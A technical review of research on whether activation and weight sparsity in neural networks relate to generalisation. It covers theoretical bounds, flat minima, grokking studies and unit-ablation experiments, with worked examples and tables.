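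Sparsity probably played a small part in that result. In the full formula, *D* depends on an "effective width" that includes the 784 inputs as well as the active neurons. With the other settings fixed, making 90 of the 100 neurons stably inactive lowers the last term by about 4%. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, making 90% of them stably inactive would lower it by about 30%. But wider networks had a smaller share of weights in stably active use, which may be why the bound didn't grow much with width.

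### Counting nonzero weights

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use weight sparsity instead. They bound the generalisation gap for a smoothed version of the error rate. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is √(*LS*/*N*), where *L* is the number of layers, *S* the number of nonzero weights and *N* the number of training examples.

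For LeNet-300-100, the digit classifier from the pruning experiments, *L* is 3, *S* is 266,200 and *N* is 60,000, which gives 3.6. Removing 99% of the weights gives 0.36. The value drops below 1 only when fewer than 20,000 weights remain, which means a sparsity above about 92%. The omitted factors would normally make the requirement stricter. Using effective sparsity here excludes disconnected weights from *S*.

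A second version of the bound covers networks in which most weights are small but not zero. It splits each weight matrix into a few large weights and many small ones, and depends on the number of large weights and the size of the small ones. Neither version requires any activation to be zero.

### Learning from fewer examples

*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies how much data it takes to learn a sparsely active network. Its networks have *n* inputs, each +1 or −1, and one hidden layer of *s* ReLU neurons, of which at most *k* are active for any input. One example is a network that looks up an entry in a list. Two inputs give the address, four hold the data, and each of four hidden neurons handles one address. At most one neuron is active at a time, but none is dead, and removing any of them makes lookups at its address fail.

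For a network with *n* input dimensions and *s* hidden neurons, at most *k* of which are active on any one input, about *ksn*/*ε*² examples are enough to reach an error of *ε*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the weights. Without the limit on active neurons, learning takes at least about *s*²/*ε*² examples. Sparsity therefore reduces the data requirement when *s* is much larger than *kn*. T5's feedforward layers don't meet this condition. They have 3,072 hidden neurons, about 83 of them active on average, so *n* would have to be well below 37, but it is 768. The threshold is lower still because *k* is a maximum, and some words activate far more neurons than average.

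Sparsity can also reduce the computation needed for learning. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, flipping one input usually changes a sparse network's output only slightly, so a fairly simple polynomial can approximate the network. A dense network can compute the product of all its inputs, which changes sign whenever any one input flips, and a broad class of algorithms needs exponentially many steps to learn this product. But for some other input distributions, learning is probably intractable even when only one neuron is active at a time. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm fits polynomials instead of training a network, so these results don't show that sparsity helps ordinary training.

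The theorems about activation sparsity all rely on ReLU's exact zeros. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that methods based on approximate sparsity lack comparable guarantees, and none of the theorems covers their critical sparsity measure.

### Flat minima

The by-product account starts from the way networks are trained. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Many researchers think this noise pushes the weights towards flat solutions, or flat minima. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argue from there to sparsity:

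1. At a flat minimum, small changes to the early layers' weights barely raise the loss.
2. Those changes alter the activations that later layers receive, so the later layers must tolerate small changes in their inputs.
3. A ReLU neuron well below zero doesn't react to small changes, because its derivative (the change in output per unit change in input) is zero. Switching neurons off therefore makes a layer more tolerant.
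4. Shrinking the weights would also work, but weights tend to grow during training. Another option is for the gradients to avoid the directions that the weights amplify most. Peng and colleagues think this is unlikely to be enough, because the weight matrices they measured amplify most directions by fairly similar amounts.

Earlier explanations covered only the first training step, two-layer networks or training with special methods. The explanation by Peng and colleagues applies to deep networks after long training, but it assumes that training finds flat minima. As a stand-in for activation sparsity, they use the sum of squared activations, which falls when activations shrink, even if none becomes zero. Their measure for derivatives is better because a ReLU's derivative is either 0 or 1, so the sum of squares counts the active neurons.

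A follow-up, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaces the argument with an exact equation for ReLU layers:

average number of active neurons = *F* / *C*

*F* is "augmented flatness", a standard flatness measure plus a correction. In a classifier, it equals the average squared gradient of the layer's incoming weights, added up over all of them. *C* is the average contribution of one active neuron to that total. Inactive neurons contribute nothing, so if three active neurons contribute 4, 8 and 12, then *F* is 24, *C* is 8 and the equation gives 3. (For transformers, the calculation pretends that each token has its own copy of the weights.)

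The equation holds for any ReLU network, including one trained on random labels, because a total divided by an average always gives the number of items. It therefore can't show that flatness causes sparsity. The harmless rescaling described earlier, with a factor of 10, makes *F* 100 times smaller, so the layer looks much flatter. But *C* shrinks by the same factor, and the same neurons stay active.

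As a ReLU version of ViT learned to classify images, *F* rose, so the layers became *less* flat by this measure. Sparsity still increased because *C* rose faster. Late in training on ImageNet, some of the sparsity disappeared. The paper doesn't explain why *F* and *C* change as they do.

Another experiment supports the emphasis on derivatives. The researchers replaced ViT's usual nonlinearity with functions that are flat over a range of inputs but output a nonzero number there. At least 70% of derivatives became zero in most of the deeper layers, while at least 70% of activations stayed nonzero in most layers. Training seems to favour neurons that don't react to small changes in their input, whatever they output. The share of zero activations measures this with ReLU, but may not with other functions.

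The researchers then tried to increase sparsity by making training noise stronger, keeping the inputs to feedforward layers large, and using a modified ReLU. The table shows the results on test images for two image transformers, ViT and Swin.

| Model and dataset | Active neurons, standard | Active neurons, modified | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 8.7% | 5.5% | 77.35% | 76.77% |
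| Swin-Base, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.1% | 79.75% | 79.82% |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54.81% | 54.60% |

If sparsity itself made these networks accurate, the modified versions should have done better. However, each model was trained only once, and the three changes could have had other effects that cancelled out any benefit from sparsity.

### Large learning rates

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre et al., 2022) traces sparsity to large learning rates. At these rates, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, so the training loss levels off well above zero. The noise in SGD grows with the loss, so it stays strong. It also affects weights more when they have more influence on the network's outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that this noise gradually shrinks any influence the network doesn't need to fit the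 data.

A ReLU neuron's weights affect the output only for inputs that activate the neuron, so the shrinking should favour neurons that respond to fewer training examples. When the learning rate later drops, the network fits the data with the few features that remain. Earlier work proved a similar effect for "diagonal linear networks", which only multiply each input by two learned numbers, but the effect is still a conjecture for ReLU networks.

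The experiments use a "feature sparsity coefficient", the average share of neurons that are active. It counts neurons whose activations correlate at 0.95 or higher as one neuron. If 40 of 100 neurons are active but form ten groups of four near-duplicates, the coefficient is 10%, although only 60% of activations are zero. A network can therefore look much sparser by this measure without producing any more zeros.

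In DenseNet, a deep image classifier, the coefficient near the output was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. In the basic setup on CIFAR-100, test error was about 60% with a small learning rate and 35% with a large one. Keeping the learning rate high for longer lowered both the coefficient and the error. Andriushchenko and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the two are causally related.

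### A common cause

Sparsity and accuracy could rise together because both depend on the learning rate, even if sparsity has no effect on accuracy.

| Learning rate | Penalty on activations | Active neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 50% | 60% |
| Small | Yes | 15% | 60% |
| Large | No | 15% | 75% |
| Large | Yes | 5% | 75% |

Sparsity and accuracy rise together across the two networks without a penalty. If large learning rates help *by* making networks sparse, the network in the second row should also reach about 75%, since it is just as sparse as the one in the third row. If it stays at 60%, sparsity is a by-product of the large learning rate. A penalty can have side effects, so researchers would need to try several ways of changing sparsity.

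The earlier experiments with L1 penalties and random labels fit the view that sparsity is a by-product. But the language models in the L1 experiment were already very sparse without the penalty, so sparsity might still matter at lower levels of sparsity. Top-k layers also helped when many training labels were wrong.

Theory from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled whether sparsity improves generalisation. Nong and Ledent's bound shows that sparse weights allow a stronger generalisation guarantee, but not that they caused a particular network's accuracy. The flatness equation is compatible with either answer.

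### Unused capacity and memorising neurons

Sparsity may also hurt generalisation, because neurons that never activate are unused capacity and a network with too few working neurons can't fit its data. Muthukumar and Sulam's bound reflects this trade-off by including training error. In a small regression task, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that very large learning rates stopped a network from fitting all its training points. The effect of losing neurons therefore depends partly on whether the network had more capacity than it needed.

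Neurons that activate very rarely can cause the opposite problem, overfitting. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained to predict a number from noisy data. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the loss curves gently enough there, and larger learning rates require gentler curves. This curvature is averaged over the training set, so a neuron that responds to one example in 1,000 adds very little to it. The neuron can therefore have large weights and fit that example's noise while the minimum still counts as flat. When the input has many dimensions, it is easy to find a direction that isolates a few examples.

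Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering". In one experiment, training with a large learning rate gave a mean squared error of 1.105, compared with 0.055 when they added an L2 penalty. They also prove that flat solutions generalise with enough data. For the hardest functions, however, they show that the error can't shrink faster than *n*^(−2/(*d*+1)), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* > 1 is the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with 5 inputs and 1,024 times as much with 19.

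Liang and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the idea that flatness leads to sparsity and sparsity to good generalisation, at least for such networks. A neuron that detects a rare but real pattern can have the same lifetime sparsity as one that has memorised noise. The result doesn't refute Andriushchenko and colleagues' conjecture, because Liang and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes the random-batch noise that the conjecture depends on. Andriushchenko and colleagues had themselves found that, in diagonal linear networks, large learning rates without random batches generally don't lead to the sparsest solution.

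## Sparsity tracked during training and compared with test accuracy

Researchers can look for a link between sparsity and generalisation by recording one network's sparsity and test performance at regular intervals during training. If sparsity changes shortly before test performance does, it might serve as an early signal. So far the results are inconsistent about the direction of the link. Sparsity has risen just before a network got worse on new data, but also as a network got better.

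### Sparsity and overfitting

Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 for *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Their basic network had four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no protection against overfitting. Its test loss began to rise after the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), shortly after sparsity jumped in the second convolutional layer. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, delayed the rise in both sparsity and test loss. Three much deeper networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception) showed a similar pattern, though sparsity rose only slightly in Xception. They trained each network three times.

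They didn't count zeros. At each position in an image, they took the outputs *a* of a layer's *D* filters *before* the nonlinearity and calculated:

*p*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σ exp(*a*ⱼ)

perplexity = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

sparsity = 1 − perplexity / *D*

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The perplexity is *D* if all the shares are equal and 1 if one filter's share is 1. Sparsity therefore ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/*D*.

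For the outputs (1, 2, 3), the shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The perplexity is 2.30, so the sparsity is 1 − 2.30/3 = 0.23. For (10, 20, 30), the largest share is over 0.999 and the sparsity is 0.67, the maximum for three filters. The measure therefore depends on the scale of the outputs. It can also differ completely from the share of zeros.

| Outputs before ReLU | Softmax-perplexity sparsity | Share of zeros after ReLU |
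|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.23 | 0% |
| 10, 20, 30 | 0.67 | 0% |
| −3, −2, −1 | 0.23 | 100% |
| −5, −5, −5 | 0 | 100% |

Growing activations could in principle explain the rise that Huesmann and colleagues saw. If a layer has many filters and their outputs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, the sparsity is approximately 1 − exp(−*s*²/2). This is 0.12 for *s* = 0.5, 0.39 for *s* = 1 and 0.86 for *s* = 2. In all three cases, half the outputs are negative, so the share of zeros after a ReLU stays at 50%.

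The same growth could also raise the test loss. Once a classifier gets most training images right, it can lower its training loss further by making its scores larger. But larger scores raise the loss on test images that it gets wrong. With two classes, if the wrong class scores 1 higher than the right one, the loss is ln(1 + *e*) = 1.31. If all the scores grow tenfold, the gap becomes 10 and the loss rises to 10.0, although the predicted class is the same. Sparsity and test loss could then rise together without any neuron switching off.

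The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Batch normalisation, which restrains the growth of activations, kept sparsity fairly steady and delayed overfitting, as expected. But an L1 penalty on the weights should also restrain growth, yet sparsity rose especially steeply under it. Huesmann and colleagues don't report the size of the activations, so the question is still open. Dividing each layer's outputs by their standard deviation before applying softmax would largely answer it.

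They also trained a network with a penalty on sparsity in every layer except the last. Here are the best test accuracies.

| Network | Epochs | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 38.5% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 30 | 32.7% |
| L2 penalty on weights | 30 | 28.7% |
| Dropout | 30 | 40.3% |
| Batch normalisation | 30 | 49.5% |
| Penalty on sparsity | 300 | 51.2% |

The penalty on sparsity clearly helped. However, a network can easily lower this kind of sparsity by shrinking its outputs, so the penalty may have worked by limiting the size of activations. The network with the penalty also trained for ten times as long. That probably doesn't explain its lead over the basic network, which was overfitting after four epochs. But the batch-normalised network's test loss showed no clear rise within 30 epochs, so more training might have closed the 1.7-point gap between it and the network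 with the penalty. The L1 and L2 networks did worse than the basic one, which suggests that those penalties were too strong.

When Huesmann and colleagues replaced half the test images with training images, the test loss no longer revealed the overfitting, but sparsity, by their measure, still rose. A reliable measure of this kind would help anyone who suspects that test data have leaked into the training set.

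### The active subnetwork

In grokking, higher sparsity has accompanied *better* test performance. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied the parity task that Leon later used, in which the label is the product of three of forty inputs. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples and repeated this five times.

To measure sparsity, they sorted the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them one by one, starting with the smallest. The "active subnetwork" is the smallest set of remaining neurons that still gives the same answer as the full network for every input. They call the number of neurons in it the "effective sparsity", so a *lower* value means a sparser network. Vysogorets and Kempe use the same term for the share of weights with no influence on the output.

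When test accuracy jumped, the active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. A network with eight neurons could use one for each possible combination of three inputs of +1 or −1. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a solution with six neurons. A solution with four exists, but none of the runs reached it. The neurons in the final subnetwork had about the same average weight size as the others until shortly before the jump, when their weights began to grow rapidly. The weights of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

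Measuring the active subnetwork tests which neurons the network needs for its answers. That subnetwork could shrink from 1,000 neurons to six without any increase in the share of outputs that are exactly zero, because a neuron with tiny weights can still output tiny positive numbers for half its inputs.

But because the measure sorts neurons by their incoming weights, the harmless rescaling described earlier can change the count. Suppose only six neurons matter. If one of them is rescaled so that its incoming weights are tiny, it becomes the first candidate for removal, so no neuron can be dropped and the count goes from six to 1,000. This is unlikely in these experiments, because weight decay tends to balance a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The measure also requires agreement on every input, so one borderline case can raise the count.

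### A plateau before grokking

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) looked for similar signs in a network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons and trained on only 1,000 images. Its initial weights were eight times their usual size, which delays generalisation. Golechha defines activation sparsity as the share of activations below a threshold, and reports that it levelled off just before test accuracy began to rise.

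The paper never states the threshold. It can't be zero if the activations come from after the ReLU, because none of them would be below it and sparsity would always be 0. With a positive threshold, sparsity can rise simply because weight decay makes the weights, and therefore the activations, smaller.

As a partial check on this, Golechha trained a second network with a small reward for large weights, so their overall size kept growing. This network also grokked, and its sparsity again levelled off beforehand. Shrinking weights are therefore not necessary for grokking or for the plateau.

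### Absolute weight entropy

Golechha also proposed absolute weight entropy, −Σ |*w*| ln |*w*|, summed over all the weights in a layer. The formula has the same form as Shannon entropy, but the absolute weights don't sum to 1 as Shannon entropy requires. The table shows how much a single weight contributes.

| Size of weight | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
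| Contribution | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.39 |

A weight's contribution peaks at a magnitude of 1/*e*, or about 0.37, so the total can fall because small weights shrink or because large weights grow. Golechha argues that weights contribute more as they grow, but this is true only below 0.37. The peak probably matters in this network. If the initial weights were eight times the PyTorch default, those between the two hidden layers were evenly spread from −0.57 to 0.57, and about a third of them started with magnitudes above 0.37.

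The measure also does not reliably measure how concentrated the weights are. Four weights of 0.1 score 0.92 and four weights of 1 score 0, although both lists are even. The list (0.4, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.37, so it seems less concentrated than four weights of 1. Dividing each weight by the total first would give a true entropy, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for any four equal weights and 0 for a single nonzero weight.

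In Golechha's experiments, the score fell sharply as both networks generalised, even though the overall size of the weights shrank in one and grew in the other. Golechha takes this as a sign that the weights were becoming more concentrated. They may have been, but the formula can produce a fall whether the weights shrink or grow, without any change in concentration.

### Late collapse after grokking

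Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained the same kind of digit network for ten million steps, 100 times as long as Golechha did, and without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "anti-grokking". According to the abstract, test accuracy fell to chance level, which would be 10% for ten digits, but according to the caption of the main graph, it fell to 50%.

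Activation sparsity rose before grokking, during it and during the collapse, apart from a slight dip near the peak in test accuracy. (The definition is the same as Golechha's, and again the paper doesn't state the threshold.) Because sparsity rose both as test accuracy improved during grokking and as it fell during the collapse, the rise alone couldn't be used to tell which was happening.

Sparsity probably rose because more neurons fell silent or because the active ones responded to fewer inputs. Growing activations are an unlikely explanation. The overall size of the weights increased throughout training, but larger activations would leave fewer values below a fixed threshold.

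Prakash and Martin present these results as support for a rival metric, which they calculate with software that Martin developed. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and look for "correlation traps", which are eigenvalues far larger than theory predicts for a random matrix. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' arrangement, so a trap generally means a few weights are extremely large. After the collapse, one weight in the first layer was about −14.8. The table shows the average number of traps in that layer.

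| | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | After ten million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the run with weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly. Prakash and Martin criticise activation sparsity because it changed direction in this run anyway. The same criticism applies to the traps, which also appeared in this run, though there were fewer of them than without weight decay.

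Traps also come close to measuring weight sparsity, in the sense of a few large weights dominating the rest. Kurtosis or the Gini index of the weights might well have detected the same change, but Prakash and Martin didn't include either in their comparison. It is also unclear how many networks the results come from, because the paper's list of settings gives a single random seed while the caption of another table mentions "various seeds".

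### Weight decay as a common cause

Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the active subnetwork to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training error is close to zero. They report similar results with weight decay one-tenth as strong, but no run without it. Weight decay could therefore cause both the sparsity and the improvement in test accuracy.

Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, trained a network to sort 8 × 8 grids of +1s and −1s into four classes by their energy in the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. The network had four hidden layers of 48 neurons. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, as the network grokked, the share of weights smaller than 0.01 rose, especially in the later layers. Test accuracy eventually reached about 83%.

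As in the earlier example of halving every weight, weight decay can raise this share without making the weights any more concentrated.

Without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at about 55%. It would be useful to know whether this network's weights became sparse anyway. Hutchison and Yevick show that sparsity didn't change without weight decay, but they use a network that also started with smaller weights. Either difference could have kept sparsity constant.

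The dropout experiment is more informative. Setting as few as 4% of activations to zero during training sped up generalisation and removed the long delay. At higher dropout rates, training and test accuracy rose at about the same time, and the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. These networks had 144 neurons per layer, but the result suggests that a network can generalise on this task without becoming much sparser.

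Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with 256 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 53. According to their results section, the percentage of inactive neurons fell rapidly while the network memorised its training data, then rose. With stronger weight decay, both this turning point and grokking came sooner. The reported rise contradicts the paper's abstract and conclusion, which state that inactive neurons decrease as the network generalises.

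### Several measures on the same networks

Leon's study from August 2026 compares about a dozen measures on the same networks, with 20 runs for each configuration. Leon took the measurements after training, so they show whether networks that generalise have anything in common, but not how sparsity changed during training.

Leon added as many as seven brain-inspired mechanisms to an ordinary network, and two of them had large effects. "Homeostasis" adjusts each neuron's threshold, aiming to keep it active for 12% of inputs. "Structural plasticity" can restrict the network to the largest 35% of its input connections. On the parity task, the plain network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 137, and the network with these two mechanisms reached it at epoch 22.

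The 15 fastest configurations on this task had an average activation sparsity of 88.2%, compared with 58.4% for the 15 slowest. All 15 fastest configurations used homeostasis, and a target of 12% active corresponds to 88% sparsity. The individual neurons can't have met the target, since 71% of them were dead on average, but the mechanism clearly pushed the networks towards sparsity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that networks become sparse on their own when they generalise quickly. The plain network was among the 15 slowest, and it also reached perfect test accuracy eventually.

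The other task, classifying points from four noisy clusters, gave less consistent results.

| Configuration | Connections kept | Activation sparsity | Step of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20% | never |
| All seven mechanisms | 100% | 82% | 2,310 |
| Five mechanisms, with homeostasis | 35% | 86% | 2,353 |
| Five mechanisms, without homeostasis | 35% | 26% | 4,122 |

The step counts are averages over the runs that reached perfect accuracy. At least some networks with 26% sparsity reached it, although they took longer than those with 86%. The plain network that failed was nearly as sparse, at 20%. Having fewer connections apparently made the difference, and activation sparsity doesn't measure the number of connections.

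In networks that already used homeostasis, reducing the connections led to 90% test accuracy sooner in all 17 comparisons, but delayed perfect accuracy in 16 of them. It also made the neurons less specialised for particular clusters. Leon concludes that successful generalisation on this task has no single signature.

### The results side by side

The last column shows how each measure would respond if activations or weights simply became larger, with their relative sizes unchanged.

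| Study | Task | Measure | Runs | Result | Effect of growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huesmann and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Softmax perplexity before the nonlinearity | 3 | Sparsity rises just before test loss rises | Looks sparser |
| Merrill and colleagues | Parity | Neurons needed to keep every answer the same | 5 | Falls to 6 or 8 neurons as test accuracy jumps | None |
| Golechha | MNIST | Share of activations below an unstated threshold | Not stated | Levels off before test accuracy rises | Looks less sparse |
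| Prakash and Martin | MNIST | Same as Golechha | Unclear | Rises during grokking and during the later collapse | Looks less sparse |
| Hutchison and Yevick | Ising model | Share of weights below 0.01 | Not stated | Rises during grokking | Looks less sparse |
| Salah and Yevick | Addition modulo 53 | Percentage of inactive neurons | Not stated | Falls during memorisation, then rises | None, if inactive means exactly zero |
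| Leon | Parity and clusters | A dozen or so measures, after training | 20 | Sparser configurations are faster on parity, but clusters show no single pattern | Depends on the measure |

Some of these results may also be specific to an unusual way of training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) examined the method of producing grokking on MNIST used by Golechha and by Prakash and Martin, with very large initial weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. It found that the early part of training made the network's hidden activations less useful for telling digits apart. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay disappeared. Sparsity in these experiments may therefore reflect how a network recovers from a bad start more than how it ordinarily trains. The paper doesn't extend this criticism to parity or modular addition, which it treats as genuine examples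 of grokking.

### What one network's history cannot show

Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with test accuracy. Take an invented network measured at five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Activation sparsity | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% |

The correlation between sparsity and test accuracy is 0.97, only slightly higher than the 0.94 correlation between checkpoint number and test accuracy. Measuring the network at 1,000 checkpoints instead of five would add little evidence, because they would all come from the same network.

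Training with several random seeds would help show whether sparsity and test accuracy are connected, provided the researchers compare when each changes in every run. Suppose test accuracy jumps at 20,000 steps with one seed and at 90,000 with another. If sparsity changes shortly before the jump in both runs, the two are probably connected in some way, but if it changes at 15,000 steps in both, they probably aren't. Papers often average the runs into a single curve, which can hide the timing in each run.

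Holding the overall size of the weights fixed would remove one common cause. Researchers could rescale each layer's weights to the same total size after every training step, or at least divide the activations by their average size before measuring them. Among the studies above, Golechha's run with growing weights comes closest to this. It shows that the plateau doesn't depend on shrinking weights, but the weights were still changing in size.

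A comparison network that fits its training data but never generalises would be especially useful. Such a network can be produced by training on random labels, with the same initial weights and weight decay as the main run. Any rise in sparsity that also occurs in this network can't be a sign of generalisation. This comparison is worth making because Li and colleagues found that image transformers became very sparse even when trained on random labels.

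Chou and colleagues did something similar with a different measure, which compares how well updates to the final layer suit the training examples and the test examples. They averaged their main results over three seeds and also trained matching networks that learned without a delay. The gap between training and test examples was large before grokking and much smaller in the matching networks, so a large gap is not a general effect of training.

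Even a well-controlled association might not be useful for prediction. During training, it is hard to know whether sparsity has levelled off or is about to rise again, although a plateau is easy to see on a finished graph. Researchers would need to fix a rule in advance, such as "sparsity has changed by less than 1 percentage point in 10,000 steps", and test it on networks not used to choose it. None of these studies tests such a rule for sparsity.

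## Ablation studies: do selective neurons matter more?

A network might work just as well without a highly selective unit, and ablation tests this directly. Papers on the subject often merge three questions that need different comparisons.

| Question | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Do selective units matter more? | Units within one network |
| Do networks with more selective units generalise better? | Whole networks, by the selectivity of their units |
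| Do networks that depend on few units generalise worse? | Whole networks, by how fast accuracy falls as units are removed |

Suppose a network has ten identical detectors for each class. Every unit is perfectly selective, but removing one probably changes nothing. If the network had only one detector per class, its units would be just as selective, but each would be essential.

### Selectivity and damage in three networks

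In 2018, Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero (in convolutional networks, one whole feature map) and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

| Network | Data | Correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
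| Two hidden layers of 128 units | MNIST | 0.095 |
| 11 convolutional layers, 2,816 feature maps | CIFAR-10 | −0.428 |
| 50-layer residual network | ImageNet | no figure, but removing selective maps did no more damage |

The MNIST correlation is tiny. With 256 units, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.06 by chance. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing the *less* selective maps tended to do more damage. When Morcos and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information gave similar results.

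They also compared selectivity with the L1 norm of each filter's weights, which other researchers had found to be a good guide to which filters matter. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm performance, but the ablations don't show this. If removing a unit barely raises the loss, the unit is dispensable, but removing a harmful unit should *lower* the loss.

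### Comparing units from different layers

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argue that analysing neurons from different layers together can hide an effect that exists within each layer.

| Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit does more damage, and the correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units, the correlation is −0.54. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It could easily arise in real networks, because Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth and that removing early units does more damage.

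Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, with 35 or 50 random starts per setting. Removing a single neuron rarely has much effect in a network with spare capacity, so they used cumulative ablation. They ranked the neurons by measures such as mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity, then removed more and more from one end of the ranking.

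When all the neurons in an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the *least* information about class did more harm than removing neurons at random. The difference was large in networks trained with dropout, where nearly all the low-ranked neurons were in the first layer. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the most informative or selective neurons generally did the most harm.

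Dead neurons explain part of this. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. Any measure that ranks dead neurons last would pass this test, so passing it reveals little about selectivity among the active ones. In the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, however, removing the least selective neurons did more harm than random removal, and networks with sigmoid functions or batch normalisation showed no clear relationship between selectivity and the effect of removal.

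Simpson's paradox probably doesn't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues either, because they found a negative correlation within early layers. They used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks and removed units one at a time. Those two differences may matter more than pooling units across layers.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the accuracy lost on each class as well as overall. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset covering 365 kinds of scene.

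Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

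Overall accuracy hardly changes because it averages over so many classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Setting a perfectly selective ReLU unit to zero can only change the network's answers for images in that unit's class, because its output is already zero for all other images. If classes are equally common, this can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points on CIFAR-10, 0.27 on Places and 0.1 on ImageNet. Unselective units have no such limit, so the loss in overall accuracy is a biased test of whether selective units matter, especially when there are many classes.

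Zhou and colleagues confirmed that more selective units did *less* damage to overall accuracy. But they did more damage to whichever class suffered most.

Even if removing a unit had only random effects, the worst-hit of 365 classes would probably lose some accuracy. Places has 200 test images per class. If removing a unit changed the outcome for a random 4% of images, half of them for the better, the worst-hit class would lose about 4 points. Losses of 10 to 50 points are much larger. As a further control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations at random, removed one of the new directions and rotated them back. Removing these random directions reduced accuracy in the worst-hit class less than removing actual units did.

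They also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class ablating that unit would harm most. In two networks not used to fit the predictor, the prediction was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among the classes.

Selective units can also matter as a group. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports experiments that silenced all the face-selective units in an image network. The more strongly images activated those units, the more silencing them impaired recognition, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing only the most selective 1% in each layer gave a correlation of −0.54.

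### Edges, colours and the size of activations

A unit can be selective for something other than a class, such as the angle of an edge. Ukita's *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, as described by Amjad and colleagues, found that removing strongly orientation-selective filters from early layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. In deeper layers, removing the selective filters had little overall effect.

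Ukita's result is compatible with the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers. Edges help identify nearly every class, so a good edge detector should have a low class selectivity index. Early units with low class selectivity may therefore include some of the most useful units and some of the most selective for particular features.

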